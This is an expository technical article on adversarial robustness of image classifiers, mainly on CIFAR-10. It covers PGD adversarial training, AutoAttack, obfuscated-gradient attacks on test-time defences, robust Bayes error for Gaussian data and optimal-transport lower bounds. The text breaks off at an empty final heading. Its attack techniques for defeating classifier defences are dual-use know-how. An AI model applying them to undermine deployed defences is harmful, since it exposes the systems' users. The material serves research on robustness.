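# The gap between adversarially trained models and the best achievable robust accuracy, and whether test-time adaptation can close it

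## Robust accuracy, adversarial training and the two gaps

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and someone can often make them return a wrong label by altering an image so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Researchers call the alteration a perturbation and the altered image an adversarial example. Adversarial training, the most widely studied remedy, trains the network on perturbed images, searching at every step for the perturbations that most harm the current network's predictions. This makes networks much more accurate under attack, but they remain much less accurate than on ordinary images.

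Most of the measurements come from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255. A norm measures the size of a perturbation as a single number, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size the attacker may use. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Researchers rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, so the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to 8 of the original levels. A colour value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, and its usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Budgets in different norms are not interchangeable. For example, a perturbation that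 changes every value by 8 levels is within the usual ℓ∞ budget but has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget, so a single successful perturbation makes the image count as a failure. Robust error is one minus robust accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that measures robust accuracy with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack, lists an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255. In April 2026 its top entry was an adversarially trained network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Most entries score far lower. *VanillaBench*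 (Bunzel, 2026) reports a mean clean accuracy of 87.49% and a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% across 98 leaderboard models published between 2018 and 2024. Their mean clean accuracy was about 7.6 points lower than that of ordinarily trained networks with the same or a similar architecture.

### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training tries to minimise a quantity called the adversarial risk. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

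$$\rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right].$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, and $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution that images and labels come from. The loss L is a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. The adversarial risk averages, over all images, the largest loss that a perturbation δ within the budget can cause for each image. If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the adversarial risk is the robust error. This 0-or-1 loss gives no useful gradient, so in practice one trains with the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label.

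Mądry and colleagues turned the formula into a procedure that alternates between an attack on the images and an update of the weights. The attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD (the attacker in fact climbs the loss, which amounts to descending its negative). It starts from a random point within the budget around the training image and repeats

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\right).$$

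The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each of the 3,072 values, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The attacker moves every value by a fixed step α in that direction. The projection Π then brings back any value that has left the permitted range, which for the ℓ∞ norm means clipping it. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 levels each, with a maximum change of 8 levels from the original value. A colour value of 120 might start at 123 and move to 125, 127 and then 129, before the projection clips it to 128.

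After the seven steps the weights move. The perturbed images replace the originals, keep their correct labels, and go through one ordinary training update,

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i),$$

where m is the number of images in the batch and η the learning rate. The old perturbations are of little use against the new weights, so the next visit to the same image begins with a new attack. With seven gradient computations for the attack and one for the weights, training costs roughly eight times as much as usual.

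Danskin's theorem gives a reason to expect this update to lower the adversarial risk, even though δ depends on θ. Under the theorem, if the loss is smooth, its gradient at the worst-case δ can be used to reduce the worst-case loss. Strictly, the theorem does not cover neural networks, because their loss has kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

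The strength of the inner attack matters a lot. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) traces adversarial training to Szegedy and colleagues in 2014, followed in 2015 by Goodfellow and colleagues, who used an attack with only one gradient step. Networks trained this way stayed vulnerable to attacks with several steps. Mądry and colleagues found the same at large perturbation budgets. The network overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that one step can produce, and had no robustness against PGD. Their own CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step version.

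### The train–test gap and the gap to the optimum

Nobody has access to the full distribution $\mathcal{D}$, so adversarial training minimises an average over the training images instead, and the result may not carry over to new images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. The network learned to fit the training images almost completely, even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was 47%, about 50 points lower. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, the same procedure gave a robust accuracy of around 90%, with only a small difference between training and test images.

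Clean accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images was about 87%, so the failure to generalise lay mainly in the attacked images. (Schmidt and colleagues actually wrote of a "standard test error" of about 87%, but they must have meant accuracy. An error of 87% is barely better than guessing among ten classes, their own figure caption describes the clean test error as good, and the comparable network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%.)

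Those 50 points are a train–test gap, which is robust accuracy on training inputs minus robust accuracy on unseen test inputs. The gap to the optimum is a different quantity, the best achievable robust accuracy minus the model's robust accuracy on unseen test inputs. The best achievable robust accuracy is one minus the robust Bayes error, the lowest robust error that any classifier could reach if the data distribution were fully known.

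The train–test gap can be much larger than the gap to the optimum. Suppose a model has 99% robust accuracy on training inputs and 70% on test inputs, and the optimum is 73%. The train–test gap is 29 points, but the gap to the optimum is only 3, so a researcher could recover at most 3 points on new images. The model can score above the optimum on its training inputs because it has seen their labels and can memorise them. The train–test gap can also be the smaller of the two. A network too small for the task might score 62% on training inputs and 60% on test inputs when the optimum is 90%, which gives a train–test gap of 2 points and a gap to the optimum of 30.

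The 2018 training curves therefore do not show how far that network was from the best classifier, but later results give a rough minimum gap for networks of its generation. RobustBench lists the network of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% robust accuracy and that of Bartoldson and colleagues at 73.71%, under the same perturbation budget and attacks. The best achievable accuracy is at least as high as any existing classifier's, so if the newer figure holds up, the older network was at least about 30 points below the optimum.

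A standard decomposition from learning theory splits the gap to the optimum by cause. Write $R(f)$ for the robust error of a classifier f, and $R^*$ for the robust Bayes error. Let $f_{\text{class}}$ be the best classifier that the chosen architecture can represent, $f_{\text{fit}}$ the one that would come out of minimising the adversarial loss on the training set exactly, and $f_{\text{trained}}$ the one that training really delivers. Then

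$$R(f_{\text{trained}})-R^*=\underbrace{R(f_{\text{class}})-R^*}_{\text{model class}}+\underbrace{R(f_{\text{fit}})-R(f_{\text{class}})}_{\text{too little data}}+\underbrace{R(f_{\text{trained}})-R(f_{\text{fit}})}_{\text{imperfect optimisation}}.$$

For example, if the corresponding robust accuracies were 90% for the optimum, 86% for the best network in the class, 72% for the exact fit and 70% for the trained network, the model class would account for 4 points of the 20-point gap, the shortage of data for 14 and the optimisation for 2.

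There is evidence that each of these can matter. For the model class, Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks gave accurate classifiers under ordinary training but returned the same label for every image under adversarial training. This is because a robust classifier has to separate whole boxes around the images, not just the images themselves, which can require a much more complicated boundary. For data, Schmidt and colleagues proved that even in a simple Gaussian model, robust classification can require far more samples than ordinary classification, whatever the learning algorithm. For optimisation, PGD only approximates the inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. This suggests that gradient methods rarely miss a much worse perturbation, though they acknowledged that isolated ones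 could exist.

The split is less clear-cut for real networks than in the formula. A large network can fit its training set in many ways that differ in robust test accuracy, so the choice of which one counts as "the" exact fit is partly a convention. The optimisation term can even be negative. In robust overfitting, robust test accuracy falls as training continues, so a network whose training is stopped early does better than one that fits the training set more closely.

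### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy depends on every perturbation within the budget, and there are too many to try because each of an image's 3,072 values can take up to 17 whole-number levels. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that the adversarial risk is often computable in theory but usually intractable in practice. Evaluators therefore run an attack and count the images that are still classified correctly. A successful attack on the frog proves that the classifier is not robust there, but a failed attack may have missed a harmful perturbation. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a gap to the optimum computed from it is, if anything, too small.

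The bound's looseness depends on the attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed one way PGD can fail. If a network's raw output scores are very large, the probability of the correct label rounds to 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. Dividing the scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing the network's decisions, and lets the attack succeed. To avoid such failures, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and use different losses, a third gradient-based attack, and a random search that needs no gradients. They tested it on more than 50 published models. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but two, and for 13 the reduction was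 more than 10%.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robust accuracy. MeanSparse, a modification of the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, and Bunzel ranks it as the most robust model on that basis. RobustBench also lists a stronger attack that works around the added component and lowers the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network. Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a lower bound requires a mathematical proof. The two bounds nearly match in one RobustBench entry, a small network with 32.24% provable and 32.64% measured robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

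### Static models, adaptation and kinds of attack

An adversarially trained network is usually a static model, meaning that its weights and the way it processes inputs stay fixed at test time. Test-time adaptation instead changes the weights, the activations (the intermediate values inside the network) or the input during inference, in response to one or more test inputs. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) note that such methods had already improved performance on naturally corrupted images and that they have more freedom than a fixed network. In terms of the split above, a system that adapts deterministically to one image is still a function from images to labels, but it may be one that the fixed network could not represent.

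Test-time adaptation makes evaluation harder, because the attacker faces an adaptation procedure as well as a network. A claim of robustness has to include what the attacker knows. In a white-box evaluation, the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the whole defence. In a black-box evaluation, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. A transfer attack computes perturbations on a substitute network and applies them to the target.

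Transfer attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy when they attacked it directly with seven-step PGD, and 64.2% when they computed the perturbations on an independently trained copy. But a transfer attack can be stronger if the defence makes the network's gradients less useful to an attacker. A black-box or transfer attack that beats a white-box attack is a sign that the white-box attack was poor. RobustBench lists a network with an added layer that solves a differential equation at 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but at 64.20% once the evaluation includes perturbations transferred from the underlying static network.

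Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences at a leading 2018 conference owed their apparent robustness to gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that did not rely on such gradients.

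Two of their techniques matter especially for defences that do extra work at test time. Suppose a defence first cleans the image with a step g that has no derivative, and then applies a network f. The attacker runs g as usual in the forward direction, but substitutes a differentiable approximation when computing the gradient. If g changes the image only a little, the identity function will do:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

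The gradient is slightly wrong, but it is usually good enough over many steps. This technique produced the lower figure for MeanSparse. If a defence instead applies a random transformation $t$ to the input, a single gradient reflects only one random draw and may mislead the attacker. The attacker then averages the gradients over many draws to attack the expected output, $\mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))]$. This requires knowing the distribution of $t$, but not which draw the defence will use.

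An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence, using full knowledge of how it works, including its test-time steps. Carlini and colleagues regard adaptive attacks as the most important part of any evaluation and give very little weight to attacks without such knowledge. They base this on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a designer should assume the enemy knows the system and keep secret only what is easy to replace, such as a key or a fresh random number. If a defence processes a whole batch of test images together, the evaluator must also decide before the attack begins whether the attacker controls one image in the batch or all of them.

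## The best possible robust classifier for Gaussian data

Researchers can derive the best robust classifier exactly for artificial data with Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions, though not for real images. They can then compare it with the classifier that is best on unmodified inputs.

### The robust Bayes error

For a budget ε, the robust Bayes error is

$$R^*_\varepsilon=\inf_f\;\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)\neq y\ \text{ for some }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big).$$

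The infimum (the lowest value, or the limit if no classifier reaches it) is taken over all measurable functions f from inputs to labels. Measurability excludes only functions too irregular to have a defined probability of error, so the definition does not limit architecture, training data or computing time. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) gives general conditions under which some classifier attains the infimum.

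Setting ε to zero gives the ordinary Bayes error. The robust Bayes error is never lower, since the attacker may leave an input unchanged. It is also much harder to find. Choosing the most probable label for each input separately minimises the ordinary error. Under attack, the label chosen at one point also affects the error on nearby inputs, because the attacker can move them there.

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with three classes on a line. Each class is Gaussian with variance 1, the means are −μ, 0 and μ, and the classes make up 35%, 30% and 35% of the data. When μ is 2 and ε is 0.95, the ordinary optimal rule gives the middle label to inputs between about −0.92 and 0.92. The attacker can push any input out of this interval, so the rule never classifies an input from the middle class correctly under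 attack. The attacker can also push some inputs from the outer classes into the interval. Dropping the middle label and splitting the line at 0 reduces the robust error from 61% to 40%, but raises the clean error from 21% to 32%.

### Deriving the optimal direction

Suppose two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common. Inputs are Gaussian with mean μ in the first class and −μ in the second. Both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget ε smaller than the length of μ. With a larger budget, the attacker could move both means to the origin, and no classifier could do better than guessing.

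A linear classifier computes the score $w^\top x$ and returns its sign, so it is right when $y\,w^\top x$ is positive. This quantity is Gaussian with mean $w^\top\mu$ and variance $w^\top\Sigma w$. The most harmful perturbation points straight against the correct side of the boundary and lowers $y\,w^\top x$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|$. The robust error is therefore

$$R_\varepsilon(w)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{w^\top\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right),$$

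where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

A non-linear classifier might still do better. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, ruled this out by considering a very simple attacker, who subtracts one fixed vector z from every input of class +1 and adds it to every input of class −1. This is a legal attack if z is no longer than ε. Any classifier then has to separate two Gaussians with means μ − z and −(μ − z). The best way to do that is a standard result, Fisher's linear discriminant. It has the direction $w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z)$ and the error

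$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{(\mu-z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z)}\right).$$

The real attacker can always choose this attack, so no classifier has a robust error below this value. The bound is highest for the z that minimises $(\mu-z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z)$, which measures how far apart the shifted means are relative to the noise. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z)$ must be a positive multiple of z at the minimum. But $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z)$ is w itself, so z = τw for some positive number τ. Substituting this into $\Sigma w=\mu-z$ gives $(\Sigma+\tau I)w=\mu$, and hence

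$$w=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad \tau\|w\|=\varepsilon.$$

The second equation holds because the attacker uses the whole budget. It has exactly one solution, since τ‖w‖ rises steadily from 0 towards the length of μ as τ grows.

It remains to check that the linear rule with this w reaches the bound. From $(\Sigma+\tau I)w=\mu$ we get $w^\top\mu=w^\top\Sigma w+\tau\|w\|^2$, and from τ‖w‖ = ε we get $\varepsilon\|w\|=\tau\|w\|^2$. The numerator in the formula for $R_\varepsilon(w)$ is then just $w^\top\Sigma w$, and the robust error is

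$$R^*_\varepsilon=\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}\right).$$

The lower bound has the same value, because $(\mu-z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z)=w^\top\Sigma w$. So this linear rule is optimal among all classifiers, including deep networks.

The optimal robust classifier is the optimal standard classifier for a problem in which the attacker has already moved the means towards each other. The shift z is also the most harmful perturbation against this classifier, so neither side can gain by changing its choice.

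Bhagoji and colleagues expressed the optimum as the solution to a convex optimisation problem. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) simplified it to $w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z)$, which holds for any norm. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives the ℓ2 form with τ, but is mainly about transformers that reach this optimum on new tasks.

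Kumano also interprets the formula for independent features with variances $\lambda_i$, where the weight on feature i is $\mu_i/(\lambda_i+\tau)$. The ordinary optimal rule divides by $\lambda_i$, so it relies heavily on features with little noise, even if their means are small. The robust rule weights features as though each had an extra variance of τ. As τ grows, the differences in noise matter less, and the direction of w approaches that of μ.

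### A two-dimensional example

Let Σ = diag(1, 0.25), μ = (1.5, 0.8) and ε = 0.5. The first feature has mean ±1.5 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean ±0.8 and standard deviation 0.5. The length of μ is 1.7, well above the budget ε.

The ordinary optimal direction is $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ = (1.5, 3.2). It puts more than twice as much weight on the second feature as on the first, because the second has little noise despite its small mean. For the robust direction, τ = 0.25 gives w = (1.5/1.25, 0.8/0.5) = (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2, so τ‖w‖ = 0.5 as required. The attacker's shift z = τw = (0.3, 0.4) moves the means from ±(1.5, 0.8) to ±(1.2, 0.4). Fisher's rule for the shifted means gives the same vector w, since (1.2/1, 0.4/0.25) = (1.2, 1.6).

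Since $w^\top\Sigma w = 1.44 + 0.64 = 2.08$, the robust error is $\Phi(-\sqrt{2.08}) \approx \Phi(-1.44)$, or about 7.5%. The table compares this rule with the ordinary optimum and with a rule that points along μ.

| Rule | Direction | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-optimal | (1.5, 3.2) | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| Robust-optimal | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.6% | 7.5% |
| Along μ | (1.5, 0.8) | 3.1% | 9.4% |

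The clean-optimal rule does worse under attack because it depends so much on the second feature. The best attack against it shifts the means by about (0.21, 0.45), which removes more than half of the second feature's mean. The rule along μ gives the second feature too little weight at a budget of 0.5, so it doesn't take full advantage of that feature's low noise. It would be close to optimal only for a budget close to 1.7.

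All three rules use the true μ and Σ, so a shortage of data doesn't explain their differences. A linear learner that minimises clean error will approach (1.5, 3.2) as its training set grows, and its robust error will stay about 0.8 points above the optimum. Kumano proves that standard training similarly leaves simplified transformers short of the robust optimum even with unlimited data, except where the clean and robust directions coincide.

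Adversarial training does not have this problem here. Among directions w scaled to have the same $w^\top\Sigma w$, the robust-optimal one has the highest average score under attack, and so the lowest average cross-entropy loss. An adversarially trained linear rule would therefore approach (1.2, 1.6) up to scale, though it may not find this direction from few samples. Dobriban and colleagues identify broad settings in which minimising a convex loss gives the same linear rule as minimising the robust error itself.

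### The optimum for ℓ∞ perturbations

The same argument works for an ℓ∞ budget, with two changes. The most harmful perturbation now lowers the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker's shift z also only has to satisfy $|z_i|\le\varepsilon$ for each feature separately. If the features are independent, the attacker does best by moving each mean towards zero by ε, or all the way if it is closer than that. The optimal weights are

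$$w_i=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(\mu_i)\,\max(|\mu_i|-\varepsilon,\,0)}{\lambda_i}.$$

Bhagoji and colleagues worked this out for features with variance 1. Statisticians call the operation soft-thresholding. In the two-dimensional example, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 reduces the means to ±(1.0, 0.3). The optimal direction is then (1.0, 1.2), and the robust error is 12.2%, higher than before because the ℓ∞ budget allows longer perturbations. With an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the optimal classifier ignores the second feature because the attacker can cancel its mean completely. Under an ℓ2 budget smaller than the length of μ, independent features lose weight but none drops out.

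An ℓ∞ attack is especially damaging when the classes differ slightly in many features. Dan and colleagues compare two problems with d independent features of variance 1. In one, every feature has a mean of ±6/√d, depending on the class. In the other, a single feature has a mean of ±6 and the rest carry no information. Both have a clean Bayes error of about one in a billion. An ℓ∞ budget of 6/√d, which is about 0.11 for d = 3,072, removes the difference between the classes in every feature of the first problem and raises its robust Bayes error to 50%. With the same budget, the robust Bayes error in the second problem is still only about two in a billion. The clean Bayes error alone is therefore not enough to determine the best achievable robust accuracy.

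### When clean and robust accuracy conflict

Whether clean and robust error conflict depends on how well the attacker's norm matches the noise in the data. If Σ is a multiple of the identity and the attacker uses the ℓ2 norm, then $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$ always points along μ, and the same rule is optimal for every attack budget. Bhagoji and colleagues show more generally that there is no conflict when the attacker's norm matches the one that Σ defines. In the example above, the two norms differed, and the robust-optimal rule had about 0.2 points lower clean accuracy and 0.8 points higher robust accuracy than the clean-optimal rule.

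Unequal class sizes create a conflict between clean and robust accuracy even when the norms match. Dobriban and colleagues studied this case with Σ equal to the identity. The direction stays the same, but the threshold moves towards the rarer class. Suppose the means are at ±1 on a line, the variance is 1, the positive class makes up 20% of the data and ε is 0.5. The clean-optimal rule classifies inputs above 0.69 as positive, while the robust-optimal rule uses a threshold of 1.39. The threshold rises because the attack effectively brings the means closer together, so each input provides less evidence about its class and the class sizes matter more.

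Replacing the clean-optimal threshold with the robust-optimal one lowers the robust error from 20.8% to 18.6% but raises the clean error from 11.2% to 13.7%. Under attack, the clean-optimal rule is slightly worse than always answering "negative", which is wrong 20% of the time. The robust-optimal rule achieves its improvement with lower accuracy on the rarer, positive class. Without an attack, it correctly classifies about 35% of positive inputs, compared with about 62% for the clean-optimal rule.

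A more flexible classifier cannot avoid this conflict. Dobriban and colleagues prove that for any classifier in this setting, some linear classifier has clean and robust errors that are no higher. Their proof uses the fact that, among all regions with a given probability under a Gaussian, a half-space gains the least probability when its boundary moves outwards by ε. A region of the same probability with a curved or broken boundary therefore exposes at least as many inputs to attack.

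Sometimes several classifiers tie for the lowest robust error. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives two-class examples in which the tied classifiers have different clean errors, so choosing the one with the lowest clean error could reduce the conflict between clean and robust accuracy. Classifiers can also tie for the lowest clean error, and some of these can be much less robust than others. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) considers data that vary in only k of d dimensions and are always zero in the rest. Weights on the empty dimensions have no effect on clean inputs, but an attacker can exploit them. Gradient descent on the clean loss leaves these weights at their initial values because their gradient is zero. The resulting classifier can be clean-optimal but fail under very small perturbations, and the more empty dimensions there are, the smaller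 the perturbation needs to be.

### When the clean-optimal classifier is itself vulnerable

In the example, where the classes share Σ, the clean-optimal rule lost less than a point of robust accuracy. It can lose far more if the classes have different covariances. *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (Richardson and Weiss, 2020) proved that if one class has almost no variance in some direction while the other varies in every direction, then almost every input of the first class lies very close to the clean-optimal boundary.

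The rule with the lowest clean error can be very vulnerable even when a much more robust classifier exists, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose both classes have mean 0, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second. The clean-optimal rule assigns only inputs between −0.03 and 0.03 to the first class, and its clean error is about 1.3%. An attacker who can shift inputs by up to 0.1 can push every input of the first class out of this band, so the robust error is about 55%. Widening the band to ±0.13 lowers the robust error to about 9% but raises the clean error to about 5%.

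Richardson and Weiss also proved that the clean-optimal rule can be robust. If both classes are Gaussian with the same small variance in every direction, the rule withstands perturbations of up to half the distance between the means for almost all inputs, in any number of dimensions. A similar guarantee holds for mixtures of many flat Gaussians if they all have the same shape and very little noise outside their main directions.

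They then used such mixtures to make realistic images with a known optimal classifier. They fitted one mixture to each class in 12 two-class problems with photographs of faces and three with handwritten digits, and drew new images from the mixtures. For each classifier, they measured the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation that an attack needed to change its answer. On the faces, perturbations below about 1.5 were almost invisible and those around 3 were obvious. For telling male from female faces, changing the optimal classifier's answer took an average perturbation of 3.3 when the mixtures had matching shapes, but only 0.9 when each class also included one much more spread-out Gaussian.

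On all 15 matching datasets, ordinarily trained convolutional networks were accurate but vulnerable, although the optimal classifier was robust. For smiling against non-smiling faces, fooling the optimal classifier took a perturbation of 3.14, while fooling the network took 0.86. Training the networks on up to a million images brought no significant improvement. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, an older method that looks for a wide margin between the classes, reached 2.23 when trained on the same kind of data. The networks' vulnerability here likely comes from how they learn, since neither the data nor the number of dimensions caused it.

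These images are blurry, and the optimal classifier labels almost all of them correctly, so the results do not establish that the optimal classifier for real photographs is equally robust. However, when Richardson and Weiss trained networks adversarially on these datasets, the networks became more robust but less accurate on clean images, even though the optimal classifier was both accurate and robust. A trade-off between accuracy and robustness in trained networks therefore does not show that the best possible classifier faces one, although people often infer this.

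## Estimating the best achievable robust accuracy on real images

The Gaussian derivation does not apply to photographs because nobody has a formula for their distribution, but the distances between images are enough to compute an upper limit on every classifier's robust accuracy. Suppose a cat photograph and a horse photograph are so close that an attacker can turn either into the same third image without exceeding the budget. The classifier gives that image a single label, so under attack it must be wrong on the cat or on the horse. Two inputs of different classes conflict if they share a reachable image. For a budget of ε in some norm, they conflict exactly when they are at most 2ε apart, because their midpoint is then within ε of each.

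### From conflicts to a minimum error

Let two classes be equally common, and imagine drawing inputs in pairs, one from each class. The two draws may depend on each other in any way, as long as each class keeps its own distribution. For a given classifier, count how many inputs in the pair it labels correctly under every perturbation. The average count is twice the robust accuracy. The count is at most 1 if the pair conflicts and at most 2 otherwise, so

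$$2\times\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;1+\Pr(\text{the pair does not conflict}).$$

This holds for every way of pairing the classes, and the pairing with the most conflicts gives the tightest limit. Let C be the smallest probability, over all pairings, that a pair does not conflict. No classifier can then have a robust error below ½(1 − C). In their 2019 paper on optimal transport, Bhagoji and colleagues proved that some classifier reaches this value, so

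$$R^*_\varepsilon=\tfrac12(1-C),\qquad C=\inf_{\text{pairings}}\Pr\big(\|x-x'\|>2\varepsilon\big).$$

Optimal transport is the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest average cost. Here the cost of a move is 0 between conflicting inputs and 1 between any others. For the two Gaussian classes, the attacker's shift z gives the best pairing.

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) derived a transport bound for a wider range of attacks, including ones that no distance describes, such as erasing pixels. The true minimum error for these attacks can be higher than the bound. The bound is exact for distance-based attacks in spaces where any two points have a midpoint, which Dohmatob identified as an important case.

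For a finite set of images, finding C becomes a matching problem. Take four cats, c1 to c4, and four horses, h1 to h4. Suppose c1 conflicts with h1 and h2, h3 conflicts with c2 and c3, and there are no other conflicts. A matching is a set of conflicting pairs in which no image appears twice. The largest one here has two pairs, for example c1 with h1 and c2 with h3. Every classifier must fail on at least one image in each pair, so it fails on at least 2 of the 8 images and its robust accuracy cannot exceed 75%. If we also pair off the remaining images, two of the four pairs do not conflict, so C is 0.5 and the formula gives the same minimum error of 25%.

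A classifier can reach 75% by giving up c1 and h3. No conflicts remain among the other six images, so it can assign the whole neighbourhood of each one to the correct class. The four conflicts cause only two losses, so the bound depends on the size of the largest matching and not on the number of conflicts. Kőnig and Egerváry proved that, with two classes, the largest matching always has as many pairs as the smallest set of images whose removal ends all conflicts.

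Bhagoji and colleagues ran this calculation on 2,000 training images from each of two classes. For cats and horses in CIFAR-10, the minimum error under an ℓ∞ attack was still zero at a budget of 0.1 (about 25/255) and rose above zero only beyond 0.2. The calculation therefore does not rule out 100% robust accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255. At 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so the minimum error is 50%. Under ℓ2 attacks, adversarial training stopped converging on these images at budgets above 1.5, although making the two classes indistinguishable would take a much larger budget.

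### Limits on the training loss

Networks train on the cross-entropy loss, so a high error rate under attack might simply mean that this loss is a poor substitute for the error itself. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, tested this explanation by computing the lowest cross-entropy loss that any classifier could have under attack. They drew a conflict graph, with a point for every image and a line between every two that conflict. For each image v, let $q_v$ be the lowest probability that the classifier gives to the correct label anywhere within the budget. If u and v conflict, both probabilities apply to their shared image, so they cannot add up to more than 1. The lowest loss solves

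$$\min_q\;-\sum_v p_v\ln q_v\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le q_v\le 1,\quad q_u+q_v\le 1\ \text{ for every conflict }(u,v),$$

where $p_v$ is the weight of image v in the data.

In the example with eight images, the best solution gives probability 1/3 to the correct label for c1 and h3, 2/3 for the four images that conflict with them, and 1 for c4 and h4. The average loss is about 0.48. A classifier that gave the correct label probability 0 for c1 and h3 could still minimize the error rate, but its cross-entropy loss would be infinite.

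The 2021 experiments used 5,000 training images per class from two-class versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The lowest possible loss stayed at zero until the ℓ2 budget reached about 3 on MNIST and 4 on CIFAR-10. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is 0.5, about an eighth of that.

On Fashion-MNIST, for dresses against sneakers, larger budgets allowed a direct comparison with trained networks. With a budget of 4.6, the lowest possible loss was 0.305, and an adversarially trained 18-layer network reached 0.349. With a budget of 5.0, the lowest possible loss was 0.401, and the network reached 0.451. Replacing the labels with probabilities based on the optimal solution cut the network's losses to 0.326 and 0.419. The gap was much wider when measured by error rate instead of loss. Since the network fell short on both measures, the choice of loss cannot fully explain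 the gap.

These gaps may be underestimates. A 50-layer network had a measured loss of 0.387 at a budget of 5.0, below the supposed minimum of 0.401. If both numbers refer to the same images, the true loss can't be below the minimum, so the attack must have missed the worst perturbation for some of them. The other measured losses could be too low for the same reason.

### More than two classes

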